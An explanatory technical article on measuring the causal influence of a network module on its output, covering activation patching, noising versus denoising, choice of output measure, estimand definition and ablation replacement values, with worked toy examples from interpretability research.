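# Estimating the causal influence of one module on a neural network's output: interventions, clamped activations and Sobol indices

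## What it means for one module to influence an output

A neural network is a large calculation made of many small steps, most of which take the results of earlier steps as input. Training chooses the numbers used in those steps, called parameters. After training, the calculation is fixed, so the same input always produces the same output scores. Researchers often want to know how much one part of the calculation matters for a particular result, such as whether a certain neuron helps a language model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A part of the network has a causal influence on an output if setting that part to another value changes the output.

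### Modules, activations and the output measure

A module is any part of a network, from a single neuron to a whole layer, whose output value an experimenter can read and overwrite during a run. The value a module produces on a given input is its activation, which is one number for a neuron and a vector, or list, of perhaps several thousand numbers for a layer. The network's structure does not determine the right module size. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied whole layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters and acknowledged that this was probably too coarse to capture everything relevant.

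Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, the residual stream. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads, which bring in information from the current position in the text and from earlier ones. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small network of neurons) works on one position at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its own output to it, so the stream is a running sum, and McGrath and colleagues write the update at layer $l$ as

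$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $z^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ the attention block's output and $m^{l}$ the MLP block's output. In their model the MLP block comes after the attention block, so $m^{l}$ can depend on $a^{l}$. After the last layer the network rescales the sum and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, which yields one raw score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary.

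Because of the running sum, a block can affect the logits in two ways. Its output stays in the sum and contributes to them directly. It is also part of the input to every later block, so it may change what those blocks add. For example, the attention block at layer 5 can raise the logit for "Rome" directly, and also raise or lower it by changing what layer 20 adds. A module at an earlier position in the text can affect the logits only indirectly, because only attention carries information from one position to another.

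A language model scores every token in a vocabulary of many thousands, but an experiment needs a single number, called the output measure. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the raw score for the correct answer minus the raw score for a chosen wrong one, such as the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". Other measures suit other questions. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured gender bias in GPT-2 by giving it the prompt "The nurse said that" and dividing the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". The result was 3.1% over 22.4%, or about 0.14.

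### The network as a causal model

The formal tool for such questions is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop. It has external variables, whose values come from outside the model, and internal variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables. A neural network already has this form. The input is external, every activation is internal, and the network's own code supplies the equations. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, state this as a proposition for feedforward networks (networks without loops) and call the correspondence trivial. A recurrent network, which does have loops, fits once one unrolls it over time. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a small version with three equations, which amount to this:

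$$h_1 = p(x), \quad h_2 = q(h_1), \quad y = r(h_2)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are hidden activations, $y$ is the output, and $p$, $q$ and $r$ are the functions that the three layers compute. The model is deterministic, so the only randomness comes from the choice of input and the choice of experiment.

An intervention, written $do(h = v)$, replaces the equation for the activation $h$ with the constant $v$. The other equations stay the same, and the network recomputes everything downstream of $h$. In a graph of the model with arrows from causes to effects, the intervention deletes the arrows into $h$ and keeps the arrows out of it. To measure the effect, the experimenter runs the network twice on the same input, first unchanged (the clean run) and then with $h$ overwritten by $v$. The effect is the output measure from the clean run minus the output measure from the second run.

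*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network, small enough to check by hand, that evaluates a logical formula and answers "true" when its output is above zero. On the input [0, 1], its two hidden activations are −0.34 and 0.94 and its output is −1.2, so the answer is "false". Setting the first hidden activation to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which changes the answer to "true". Subtracting the new output from the original gives an effect of −1.2 − 0.48 = −1.68, which is negative because the intervention raised the output.

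The interesting questions about a module's influence are how large it is, on which inputs it occurs and along which route. Whether the module has any influence at all is usually uninteresting. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to all the neurons downstream, and so only reproduce the wiring diagram.

### An unusually favourable setting

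Most of what makes causal questions hard in medicine and economics does not apply to neural networks. A doctor who gives a patient drug A never learns what drug B would have done to the same patient at the same moment. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig and colleagues note that their method avoids it, because one can run the same sentence through the same network under any number of interventions and compare the results.

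Hidden common causes are the other major difficulty. If people who take a drug are sicker to begin with, the drug will look harmful in the records even if it does nothing. A network also has many common causes, above all the input, so its activations are correlated. But an intervention cuts the module off from whatever normally determines its value, the experimenter holds the input fixed between the two runs, and no unrecorded outside factor can affect the calculation. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call networks "completely closed and controlled systems" for this reason.

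As McGrath and colleagues observe, the researcher knows a network's causal model down to each parameter and can read every variable at once, but there are enormous numbers of parameters, and they have no obvious meaning. A researcher can therefore measure a neuron's effect on the output precisely without knowing what the neuron is for.

The causal model describes only the network. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) considers a network that predicts income from education, job role and socioeconomic status. In the world, status affects education, but an ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so changing the status input leaves the education input unchanged. The measured effect is therefore the effect of the status input on the prediction, not the effect of status on a person's income.

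### What an effect is relative to

Even with perfect control, the measured effect of a module depends on the choice of inputs, replacement value and output measure, so a module has no single influence independent of these choices.

A module's effect on the output can depend on the input because modules interact. Suppose a network computes $y = ab$, an example that Chattopadhyay and colleagues use. Lowering $a$ from 3 to 2 lowers $y$ by 5 when $b$ is 5, and by 100 when $b$ is 100. Chattopadhyay and colleagues regard it as misleading for the score of $a$ to depend on $b$ like this, so they average over the other inputs. Averaging gives a steadier number, but explaining one particular output still requires knowing the effect on the input that produced it.

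Whether an intervention changes the output can depend on the replacement value. Many neurons compute $y = \max(0, h)$, which passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. If $h$ is −2, setting it to −1 has no effect, but setting it to 3 raises the output by 3. In language models, the replacement value often comes from a run on another prompt, and the choice of prompt determines which modules the experiment locates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the modules that process the landmark. If the activations come from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead, the experiment locates the modules that process the prompt's language and may not affect recall of the fact.

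An intervention's effect depends on the output measure. For example, raising the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" by 2 each changes the logit for "Rome" but not the difference between the two logits.

Asiaee's rule for stating results is to declare a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score, and to treat the reported number as an average over both distributions. In one of his examples, each of a set of internal values has a fixed probability of being replaced by its value on another input. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the claim from one about mild disturbances to one about severe ones.

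### Seeing a module and setting it

A module's activations can predict the output even when the module has no influence on it. Suppose module A passes on the input $x$, module B copies module A, and the output is $y = 2A$. B's activations predict the output perfectly, although the output takes nothing from B. Recording activations over many inputs and looking for the ones that predict the output takes less computation than intervening on the network, but it can't distinguish B from A in this case.

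| Input $x$ | A | B | $y$, clean run | $y$ after $do(B = 0)$ | $y$ after $do(A = 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

B predicts the output perfectly, since $y = 2B$ on every input, but setting B does not change the output. If the three inputs are equally common, the average of $y$ over the runs in which B *happens to be* 3 is $E[y \mid B = 3] = 6$. When someone *sets* B to 3, the average is $E[y \mid do(B = 3)] = 4$, as it is for any other value of B. A and B agree on every input, so no number of clean runs can show which one influences the output, but intervening once on each can.

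Probes, the small models that researchers commonly train to extract information from a network's activations, can find information that does not influence the output. Geiger and colleagues construct a network that adds three integers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its three hidden units hold $i + j$, $i + j + k$ and $k$, and the output copies the middle one, so the first unit has no influence on it. A probe still finds $i + j$ in the first unit without error, which wrongly suggests that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. On the input (1, 2, 3), the first unit holds 3 and the output is 6. If we overwrite the first unit with 9, the value it would have on (4, 5, 6), the output is still 6. In a network that did add in two steps, the same intervention would give 9 + 3 = 12. The intervention therefore distinguishes the two networks, even though they return the same answer on every input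 and the probe gives the same result for both.

### A change in the output, or a share of its variance

There are two broad ways to measure influence. The first is the change in the output measure under a stated intervention, as in all the examples so far. This change has a sign and the units of the output, and averaging it over inputs gives an average causal effect.

The other way is to vary many modules at random, record the output each time, and calculate how much of the output's variance (its mean squared distance from its average) is due to each module. Suppose $y = 3A + B$, where A and B are set independently with equal standard deviations. A then contributes nine times as much variance as B, so A accounts for 90% and B for 10%. These shares don't show the direction of an effect, so $y = -3A + B$ would give the same figures. They also depend on how widely the experimenter varies each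 module. Doubling B's standard deviation raises its share to 4/13, about 31%, even though the network hasn't changed.

*Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) contrasts local sensitivity, the slope of a function at one chosen point, with global sensitivity, which covers the function's behavior across a whole region, including the effects of inputs in combination. In the paper's example, two inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. Each may explain little of the output alone while the pair explains a great deal, which indicates that compounds containing both elements are responsible.

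Variance shares do not escape the distinction between seeing and setting. In the copying network, with A and B varying as they naturally do, B "explains" 100% of the variance of $y$. Set A and B independently at random and the share of B drops to zero. The arithmetic is the same in both cases; only the second involves an intervention on B. (Activations that vary together raise further problems of their own.)

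### Where the methods came from

The variance approach is older and originated outside neural network research. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (published in Russian in 1990 and in English in 1993), Sobol′ proved that a function can be split into parts that depend on single variables, pairs and larger groups. He also proposed a way to estimate the function's sensitivity to any group of variables by random sampling. In 2001, he called the sensitivity indices "more or less evident" and considered the algorithm for estimating them the main breakthrough, because it needs only values of the function. For the same reason, it can be used on a neural network, which can easily be run even though solving it on paper is hopeless.

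In 2019, Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied the interventional approach to attribution, which scores parts of a network or its input by importance. They computed the average causal effect of individual input neurons and believed theirs was the first causal attribution method for neural networks. Their method combines the hidden layers into a single function from input to output, so it doesn't measure the effects of internal modules.

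A year later, Vig and colleagues applied mediation analysis to the modules inside a network. This method separates a drug's direct effect from its effect through a side effect. For example, a drug may cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. In their experiments, the mediator was a neuron or an attention head instead of aspirin. Changing "nurse" to "man" in the prompt moved the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. To measure how much of such a change passes through one module, they kept the original prompt and set only that module to the value it has under the altered prompt. Relatively few modules accounted for much of the effect. The approach spread widely enough that a survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), could organise research on the inner workings of networks around it.

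*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) applied Sobol indices to image classifiers. The method divides an image into regions and draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each. At 1 the region is unchanged, at 0 it is replaced by a baseline such as black, and in between it is a mixture of the two. Running the classifier on many such images gives the share of the variance in its score due to each region, alone and in combination with others. The main aim was to measure combinations, because covering either an eye or the mouth of a face may barely lower the score, while covering both lowers it a lot. To score a head or a layer, one mixes its activation with a baseline value instead of mixing image regions.

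## Defining the quantity to estimate

A module's influence depends on choices such as the prompts and the output measure, so two researchers can study the same attention head and report different numbers without either making a mistake. Writing down the estimand, the exact quantity the experiment should estimate, before the first run makes clear what each number means. It also makes it harder to later pick whichever combination of prompts and measures gives the clearest result.

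### What to write down first

Many of the studies below use the same task. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Researchers call this indirect object identification, or IOI, and have studied it mostly in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A plan for one experiment on it might look like this:

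| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Module and token position | Head 9 in layer 9, at the last token |
| Input distribution | IOI sentences whose names are single tokens |
| Contrasting input | The same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary" |
| Output measure | Logit for "Mary" minus logit for "John" |
| Direction of patching | From the contrasting run into the clean run |
| Averaging rule | Mean over sentence pairs, keeping the signs |

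The plan should include the token position because a head produces a separate output at every position, and overwriting one output is a smaller intervention than overwriting all of them. The size of the module also matters. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 adjacent MLP layers and compared the results with the summed effects of patching the same layers one at a time. The highest effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as large, respectively, when they patched the layers together. A window's score therefore measures the joint effect of its layers, and one shouldn't attribute it to the middle layer.

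The contrasting input determines which modules the experiment can find, as with the Colosseum prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare several contrasts for IOI. Changing "John and Mary … John" to "John and Mary … Mary" alters both the right answer and its position in the sentence. Changing it to "Mary and John … Mary" alters the right answer but keeps it as the second name. A head that only tracks position would therefore show an effect in the first experiment and none in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow contrasts for exploring and broad ones, such as replacing all the names, for confirming that a circuit is complete.

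This choice has affected published results. GPT-2 small has three known "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of them when they changed only the second mention of the subject in the prompt, but almost every variant of their method found all three when they changed the other two names instead.

### The runs, one by one

A patching experiment needs three passes through the network for each pair of prompts:

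1. Run the clean prompt, save the module's activation and record the output measure. Suppose the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 3.
2. Run the contrasting prompt, save the module's activation and record the same measure, still "Mary" minus "John". Because "John" is now the right answer, suppose it is −3.
3. Run one of the two prompts again. When the calculation reaches the chosen module and position, overwrite the activation with the one saved from the other prompt, let everything downstream recompute, and record the measure.

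In noising, the third pass runs the clean prompt with the module's value from the contrasting prompt, to measure how much of the behaviour is lost. For example, the logit difference might fall from 3 to 2.4. In denoising, the third pass runs the contrasting prompt with the module's value from the clean prompt, to measure how much of the behaviour returns. Here the logit difference might rise from −3 to −1.

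The two prompts need the same number of tokens, or their positions will not line up. This is easy to get wrong because models split words into tokens differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

The first two passes happen once per pair and the third once per module, so a sweep over 144 heads takes 146 passes per pair, or 290 for both directions. Sweeps are slow on larger models. Nadaf (2026) reports in *reward-lens* that patching all 64 blocks of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 30 minutes for a single pair on one A100 processor.

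### The formulas

Write $Y(a, h(b))$ for the output measure when the network runs on input $a$ while module $h$ has the value it takes on input $b$. With $x$ as the clean input and $x'$ as the contrasting one, the average effects over pairs are

$$\text{noising effect} = E[\,Y(x, h(x)) - Y(x, h(x'))\,]$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = E[\,Y(x', h(x)) - Y(x', h(x'))\,]$$

The denoising formula subtracts the unaltered run from the patched one, so both effects are positive when the module's clean value favours the clean answer. In the example, noising gives 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 and denoising gives −1 − (−3) = 2.

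The average causal effect needs no second prompt. In its textbook form it compares two settings of a variable, $E[y \mid do(h=1)] - E[y \mid do(h=0)]$. Activations can take any value in a range, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare one value $\alpha$ with a baseline:

$$ACE(\alpha) = E[\,y \mid do(h = \alpha)\,] - \text{baseline}$$

$$\text{baseline} = E_{\alpha'}\big[\,E[\,y \mid do(h = \alpha')\,]\,\big], \quad \alpha' \text{ uniform on } [\text{low}, \text{high}]$$

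The baseline is the average output when $h$ is set to a value drawn uniformly at random from its range. If $h$ has a meaningful reference value, the average output at that value can be the baseline instead. The same formula works for hidden neurons.

In the earlier network $y = ab$, $a$ lies between 0 and 4, and $b$ is 5 on half the inputs and 100 on the other half, so the mean of $b$ is 52.5. Setting $a$ to 3 gives an average output of 157.5. The uniform baseline, which averages over $a$ from 0 to 4, is 2 × 52.5 = 105, so the average causal effect is 52.5. With a fixed reference value of $a = 0$, the effect would be 157.5. Setting $a$ to 2 has an effect of exactly zero under the uniform baseline, even though $a$ influences the output. It is therefore better to report the effect over the whole range of $\alpha$ than at one point.

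### One measurement, several names

The literature has no settled vocabulary for these quantities, partly because researchers disagree about what to count as the cause. If the cause is the change of prompt, the module is an intermediate step, and patching it measures an "indirect effect", the term used in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024). If the cause is the module itself, the same measurement gives its "total effect", as in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) also treats the module as the cause, but uses "indirect effect" only for the part of the effect that passes through later layers.

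A second source of confusion is that "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl defined it in 2001 with everything except the mediator held at its baseline value, which corresponds to denoising. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls that quantity the pure indirect effect and uses "natural" for the version that corresponds to noising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses VanderWeele's terms.

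| What the experimenter changes | Names in use |
|---|---|
| The whole prompt | Total effect (of the prompt) |
| One module, by noising | Natural indirect effect (Vaidvanathan and colleagues); total indirect effect (epidemiology) |
| One module, by denoising | Pure indirect effect (Vaidvanathan and colleagues); natural indirect effect (Pearl) |
| One module, in either direction | Indirect effect (*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*); total effect of the module (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*) |

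Reddy and colleagues note that the average causal effect of an input feature is also called the "average total causal effect". Readers therefore can't tell from a phrase like "the indirect effect of head 9.9" which experiment a paper is reporting, and have to look for the formula.

### Necessary or sufficient

Noising and denoising measure different things, even though each looks like the reverse of the other. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two small circuits. Suppose modules A and B are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the contrasting one. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both modules are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if either is. The last row of the table adds a circuit that outputs the average of A and B.

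| Output | Clean run | Contrasting run | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 1 → 0, effect 1 | 0 → 0, effect 0 |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 → 1, effect 0 | 0 → 1, effect 1 |
| (A + B)/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 → 0.5, effect 0.5 | 0 → 0.5, effect 0.5 |

In the AND gate, noising A changes the output, while denoising A has no effect on it because B still has its contrasting value. In the OR gate, noising A has no effect on the output because B still has its clean value, while denoising A restores the output. The results for B are the same. A researcher who used only denoising would miss both modules of the AND gate, and one who used only noising would miss both modules of the OR gate.

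A large noising effect supports the claim that the module's clean value is necessary for the behaviour when the rest of the network is in its clean state. A large denoising effect supports the claim that the clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour when the rest of the network is in its contrasting state. Neither claim implies the other, and an effect of zero in one direction doesn't show that the module is irrelevant.

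Restoring a module's activation can be sufficient to recover the answer even when the module depends on others to compute it. In another made-up circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron restores the answer, but denoising the head does not. The neuron's saved value already includes the effect of the head's output, so restoring that value also restores everything upstream that passed through it. Noising the head breaks the answer, which shows that the neuron does not produce it alone.

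The difference between the two effects has a use of its own. Subtracting one formula from the other gives what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the interaction between the module and the rest of the network:

$$Y(x, h(x)) - Y(x, h(x')) - Y(x', h(x)) + Y(x', h(x'))$$

The difference between the two directions is 1 for the AND gate, −1 for the OR gate and 0 for the average. It is provably zero whenever the later layers respond linearly to the change, and its maximum possible size shrinks as the clean and contrasting activations move closer together. As a practical rule, the direction matters more when the prompts differ more.

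Their measurements on GPT-2 small are consistent with this. They ranked all the heads by noising and by denoising and computed the correlation between the rankings. For subject–verb agreement, where the contrast changes one word from singular to plural, the correlation was 0.996. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the contrast swapped the two names and 0.509 when it replaced all the names with unrelated ones. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, replacing all the names gave a correlation of only 0.15, so noising and denoising pick out largely different heads there.

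There is also some evidence that both kinds of gate occur in real models. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, searched GPT-2 small for the connections that matter in IOI, once by noising and once by denoising. They classed connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as additive. They then removed one or two connections into the same module. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little, as expected from their classes. However, some additive connections are misclassified unless the two searches keep about the same number of connections. Chen and colleagues recommend running both searches. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as circuits found by noising alone, but they were more complete,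 since removing them from the model did more damage.

### Choosing the output measure

The usual candidates are the logit difference, the probability of the right answer and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

The logit difference suits transformers because modules add their outputs to a running sum. A head that always adds 1 to the logit for "Mary" and nothing to "John" changes the logit difference by 1 whatever the other modules do, apart from the final rescaling. But its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends heavily on what that probability already is. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 1% to about 7%, from 27% to 73%, or from 99% to 99.9%. A researcher who uses probability will therefore give the most credit to modules that act when the probability is near 50%.

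Heimersheim and Nanda point out that logit difference also has a weakness. In the contrasting run the model strongly prefers the wrong name, so any patch that damages the model will weaken that preference. In the example above, a patch that damaged the model until it was indifferent between the names would move the logit difference from −3 to 0, which looks like restoring half of the clean behaviour. Checking the two logits separately reveals the damage, because the logit for "John" will have fallen sharply while the logit for "Mary" has not risen.

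KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

$$D_{KL}(P_{clean} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{clean}(t) \log \frac{P_{clean}(t)}{P(t)}$$

where $t$ runs over the vocabulary. It catches changes that a comparison of two names would miss, but it has no direction. Suppose a model can only answer "Mary" or "John" and gives "Mary" 80% in the clean run. A noising patch that raises this to 90% has a divergence of 0.044, and one that lowers it to 70% has a divergence of 0.026, although the first helped the right answer and the second hurt it. KL also counts changes to tokens that have nothing to do with the task, which is why some researchers prefer plain accuracy. But accuracy only changes when the top answer changes, so a module that contributes a tenth of the effect may score zero, or may get all the credit for tipping the balance.

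### Experiments on the choice of measure

Zhang and Nanda's 2023 study was, to their knowledge, the first systematic test of how much these choices matter. They used only denoising, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared the three measures above and also compared making the contrasting input by swapping key words for similar ones with making it by adding random noise to the vectors that represent those words.

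In one study of factual recall, researchers patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". An influential earlier paper had proposed that the model retrieves the fact at the last token of the subject. When the researchers swapped words and measured probability, the effects at that token added up to 4.33 times those at the middle tokens of the subject. When they measured logit difference instead, the ratio was 1.22. With random noise in place of swapped words, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference. The same model could therefore appear to support the proposal strongly or hardly at all, depending on the type of corruption and the measure, which many papers mention only in passing.

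For IOI, they averaged over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. GPT-2 small has two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head, counting from zero), that push towards the wrong name. With swapped words, they detected both heads using logit difference or KL divergence, but only 10.7 using probability. The mean effect on probability was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a harmful head needed an effect below −0.027 to be detected, and the effect of 11.10 was −0.022. Harmful effects were this small because the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the contrasting run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. When they replaced all three names in the prompt with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability but still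 detected both using logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend logit difference and advise against probability. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, since each takes almost no extra compute once the run is done, and trusting logit difference most when the measures disagree.

Later work has mostly kept this advice and adapted it to tasks with more than two answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a task with ten possible answers and subtracts the mean logit of the other nine from the logit of the original answer. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* compares the right answer's logit with the mean logit of all four options, because some modules help the right answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones. A reward model scores a whole answer with a single number, so Nadaf uses the score itself.

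For tasks where raw logits can mislead, for instance because neighbouring tokens absorb much of the probability, *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports the probability of the clean answer minus that of the contrasting answer. This difference always lies between −1 and 1, and it extends easily to questions with many right answers, such as any year after 1917, by adding up their probabilities. Subtracting the contrasting answer's probability leaves more room for harmful modules to show an effect, but the measure still flattens near its limits. It makes sense as a second measure, which is how the paper uses it.

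### Fractions and averages

Researchers often divide an effect by the gap between the clean and contrasting runs, so that results from different prompts share a scale:

$$\text{fraction restored} = \frac{Y_{patched} - Y_{contrasting}}{Y_{clean} - Y_{contrasting}}$$

In the running example, denoising restores 2/6, or 33%, but the fraction can also be below 0 or above 1. Nadaf found that patching the first MLP block changed a reward model's score by 30.31 units on one pair of answers, while the average gap between the better and worse answers across 200 such pairs was 6.4.

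The fraction becomes unstable when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, because the gap is then small. Suppose three pairs have gaps of 4, 4 and 0.1, and patching changes the output measure by 1, 1 and 0.3. The fractions are 25%, 25% and 300%, and their mean is 117%, as if patching this one module more than restored the behaviour. The third pair, where the model hardly showed the behaviour, contributes 100 of those 117 percentage points. Dividing the total effect by the total gap instead gives 2.3/8.1, or 28%.

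Another remedy is to drop pairs with small gaps. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) does this and keeps 229 of 256 pairs in one task. The result then applies only to inputs on which the model clearly shows the behaviour. The researcher should therefore include the cutoff in the definition of the input distribution and fix it before seeing any effects.

Averaging can also hide an effect completely. Imagine a head that always adds 2 to the logit of whichever name comes first in the sentence. When the first name is the right answer, setting the head to zero lowers the logit difference by 2. When the second name is right, it raises the logit difference by 2. If both orders are equally common, the mean effect is zero, although the head changes the output by 2 on every prompt. The mean absolute effect is 2, which reveals the influence but not its direction. Reporting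 the mean for each order separately gives both. (How much effects vary between inputs is also what determines the uncertainty of the mean.)

Effects of opposite sign can also cancel across modules. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones may match the full model's performance exactly, and so look complete.

### Stating the estimand in one sentence

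The decisions fit into a template:

> The quantity to estimate is the average drop in [output measure], over [input distribution], when an experimenter runs [network] on [clean input] and sets [module] at [token positions] to its value on [contrasting input].

For head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, the experiment by Vaidvanathan and colleagues gives:

The quantity to estimate is the average drop in GPT-2 small's logit difference, the indirect object's logit minus the subject's, when an experimenter replaces the output of head 9.9. The experimenter runs the model on an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt and sets the head's output at every token position to its output on the same prompt with three unrelated names. The average is over the prompts that the IOI dataset code generates.

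The estimate from 1,000 pairs is 0.294, which ranks the head 12th out of 144. If the experimenter instead runs the prompt with the unrelated names, sets the head to its clean value and measures the rise in the logit difference, the estimate is 2.575, the highest of any head.

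## Choosing the value a module is set to

The experiment on head 9.9 replaced the head's output with its output on a prompt with unrelated names. The experimenter could instead have set the output to zero or to its average over many prompts, and would probably have measured a different effect each time. With each replacement value, the experimenter is asking a different question about the module.

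A hypothetical neuron illustrates the differences. Its value is 3 when the subject of a sentence is plural ("The keys on the table") and 1 when it is singular ("The key on the table"), and both kinds of sentence are equally common. The rest of the network squares this value, so the output measure is 9 for plural subjects and 1 for singular ones.

### Deleting information and inserting it

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which overwriting a module can damage the output. In deletion, later layers lose information that the original value carried. In what they call spoofing, the new value gives later layers wrong information.

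Suppose an experimenter sets the neuron to 1 while the network processes the sentence about keys. The later layers then receive a signal that there is only one key, which is different from receiving no information about number. If other neurons still indicate a plural, this combination may never have occurred in training, and the output can be worse than a guess.

To measure what a module contributes, the replacement value should remove the information the module carries about the input (deletion) without passing misleading information to later modules (spoofing). No value achieves this completely, but some come much closer than others.

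### Five common replacement values

The table shows how each replacement changes the output in the example. The error is the squared difference from the clean output, averaged over plural and singular sentences.

| Replacement value | Output, plural (clean run: 9) | Output, singular (clean run: 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Dataset mean, 2 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| Random resample, 3 or 1 | 9 or 1 | 9 or 1 | 32 |
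| Value on the contrasting input | 1 | 9 | 64 |
| Optimised constant, 2.24 | 5 | 5 | 16 |

Setting a module to zero shows how the network performs when the module outputs nothing. This makes sense for a module that often outputs zero, but the example neuron never does, so zero is as unusual an input to the later layers as 4 would be. Some networks learn with dropout, which sets random modules to zero during training, and their later layers learn to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson point out that zero ablation measures the effect of deleting a module well in such networks. However, dropout also encourages a network to spread the same work over many modules, which makes it harder to attribute the output to any one of them.

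Setting a module to its dataset mean keeps the part of its activation that is the same on every input and removes the part that varies, so it measures how much the output depends on that variation. The result depends on the dataset. If nine in ten sentences had plural subjects, the neuron's mean would be 2.8, and setting the neuron to 2.8 would lower the output for a plural sentence only from 9 to 7.84. The mean can also be a value that no input produces, like the 2 in the example, and its effect on later layers isn't necessarily neutral.

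Random resampling replaces the module's value with its value on another input from the same dataset, called the donor. The module therefore always has a value it really produces, and the experiment measures how the network performs when the module's information is unrelated to the input. But in the example, half of the donors have the same grammatical number as the original sentence and change nothing, while the other half insert the wrong number. The average effect describes neither case, and estimating it takes many donors.

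Setting a module to its value on a matched contrasting input tests whether the module carries the difference between two particular prompts. Whatever the prompts share stays in place, which limits contradictions with the rest of the network. The main practical weakness is that for many behaviours nobody knows how to write pairs of prompts that line up token by token. The choice of contrast also affects the result. Replacing all the names in an IOI prompt removes the information about the answer, whereas changing "keys" to "key" inserts the opposite answer. The second kind of contrast produces the largest error in the table because the inserted information is wrong every time.

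Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, is to look for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; E_x\big[\,L(M(x, a),\, M(x))\,\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the network's clean output, $M(x, a)$ is its output with the module set to $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart they are. In practice, $a$ starts at the mean and gradient descent improves it. The result shows how well the network could perform without any information from the module about the current input.

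The optimised constant can't give a higher average error than zero, the mean or a random resample. Zero and the mean are constants, so they were among the candidates. The error of a random resample is an average of the errors of many constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. In the example, always setting the neuron to 3 gives an error of 32, and so does always setting it to 1, so drawing between them at random also gives 32. The guarantee doesn't apply to the contrasting input, whose value changes with the clean input and can carry information about it.

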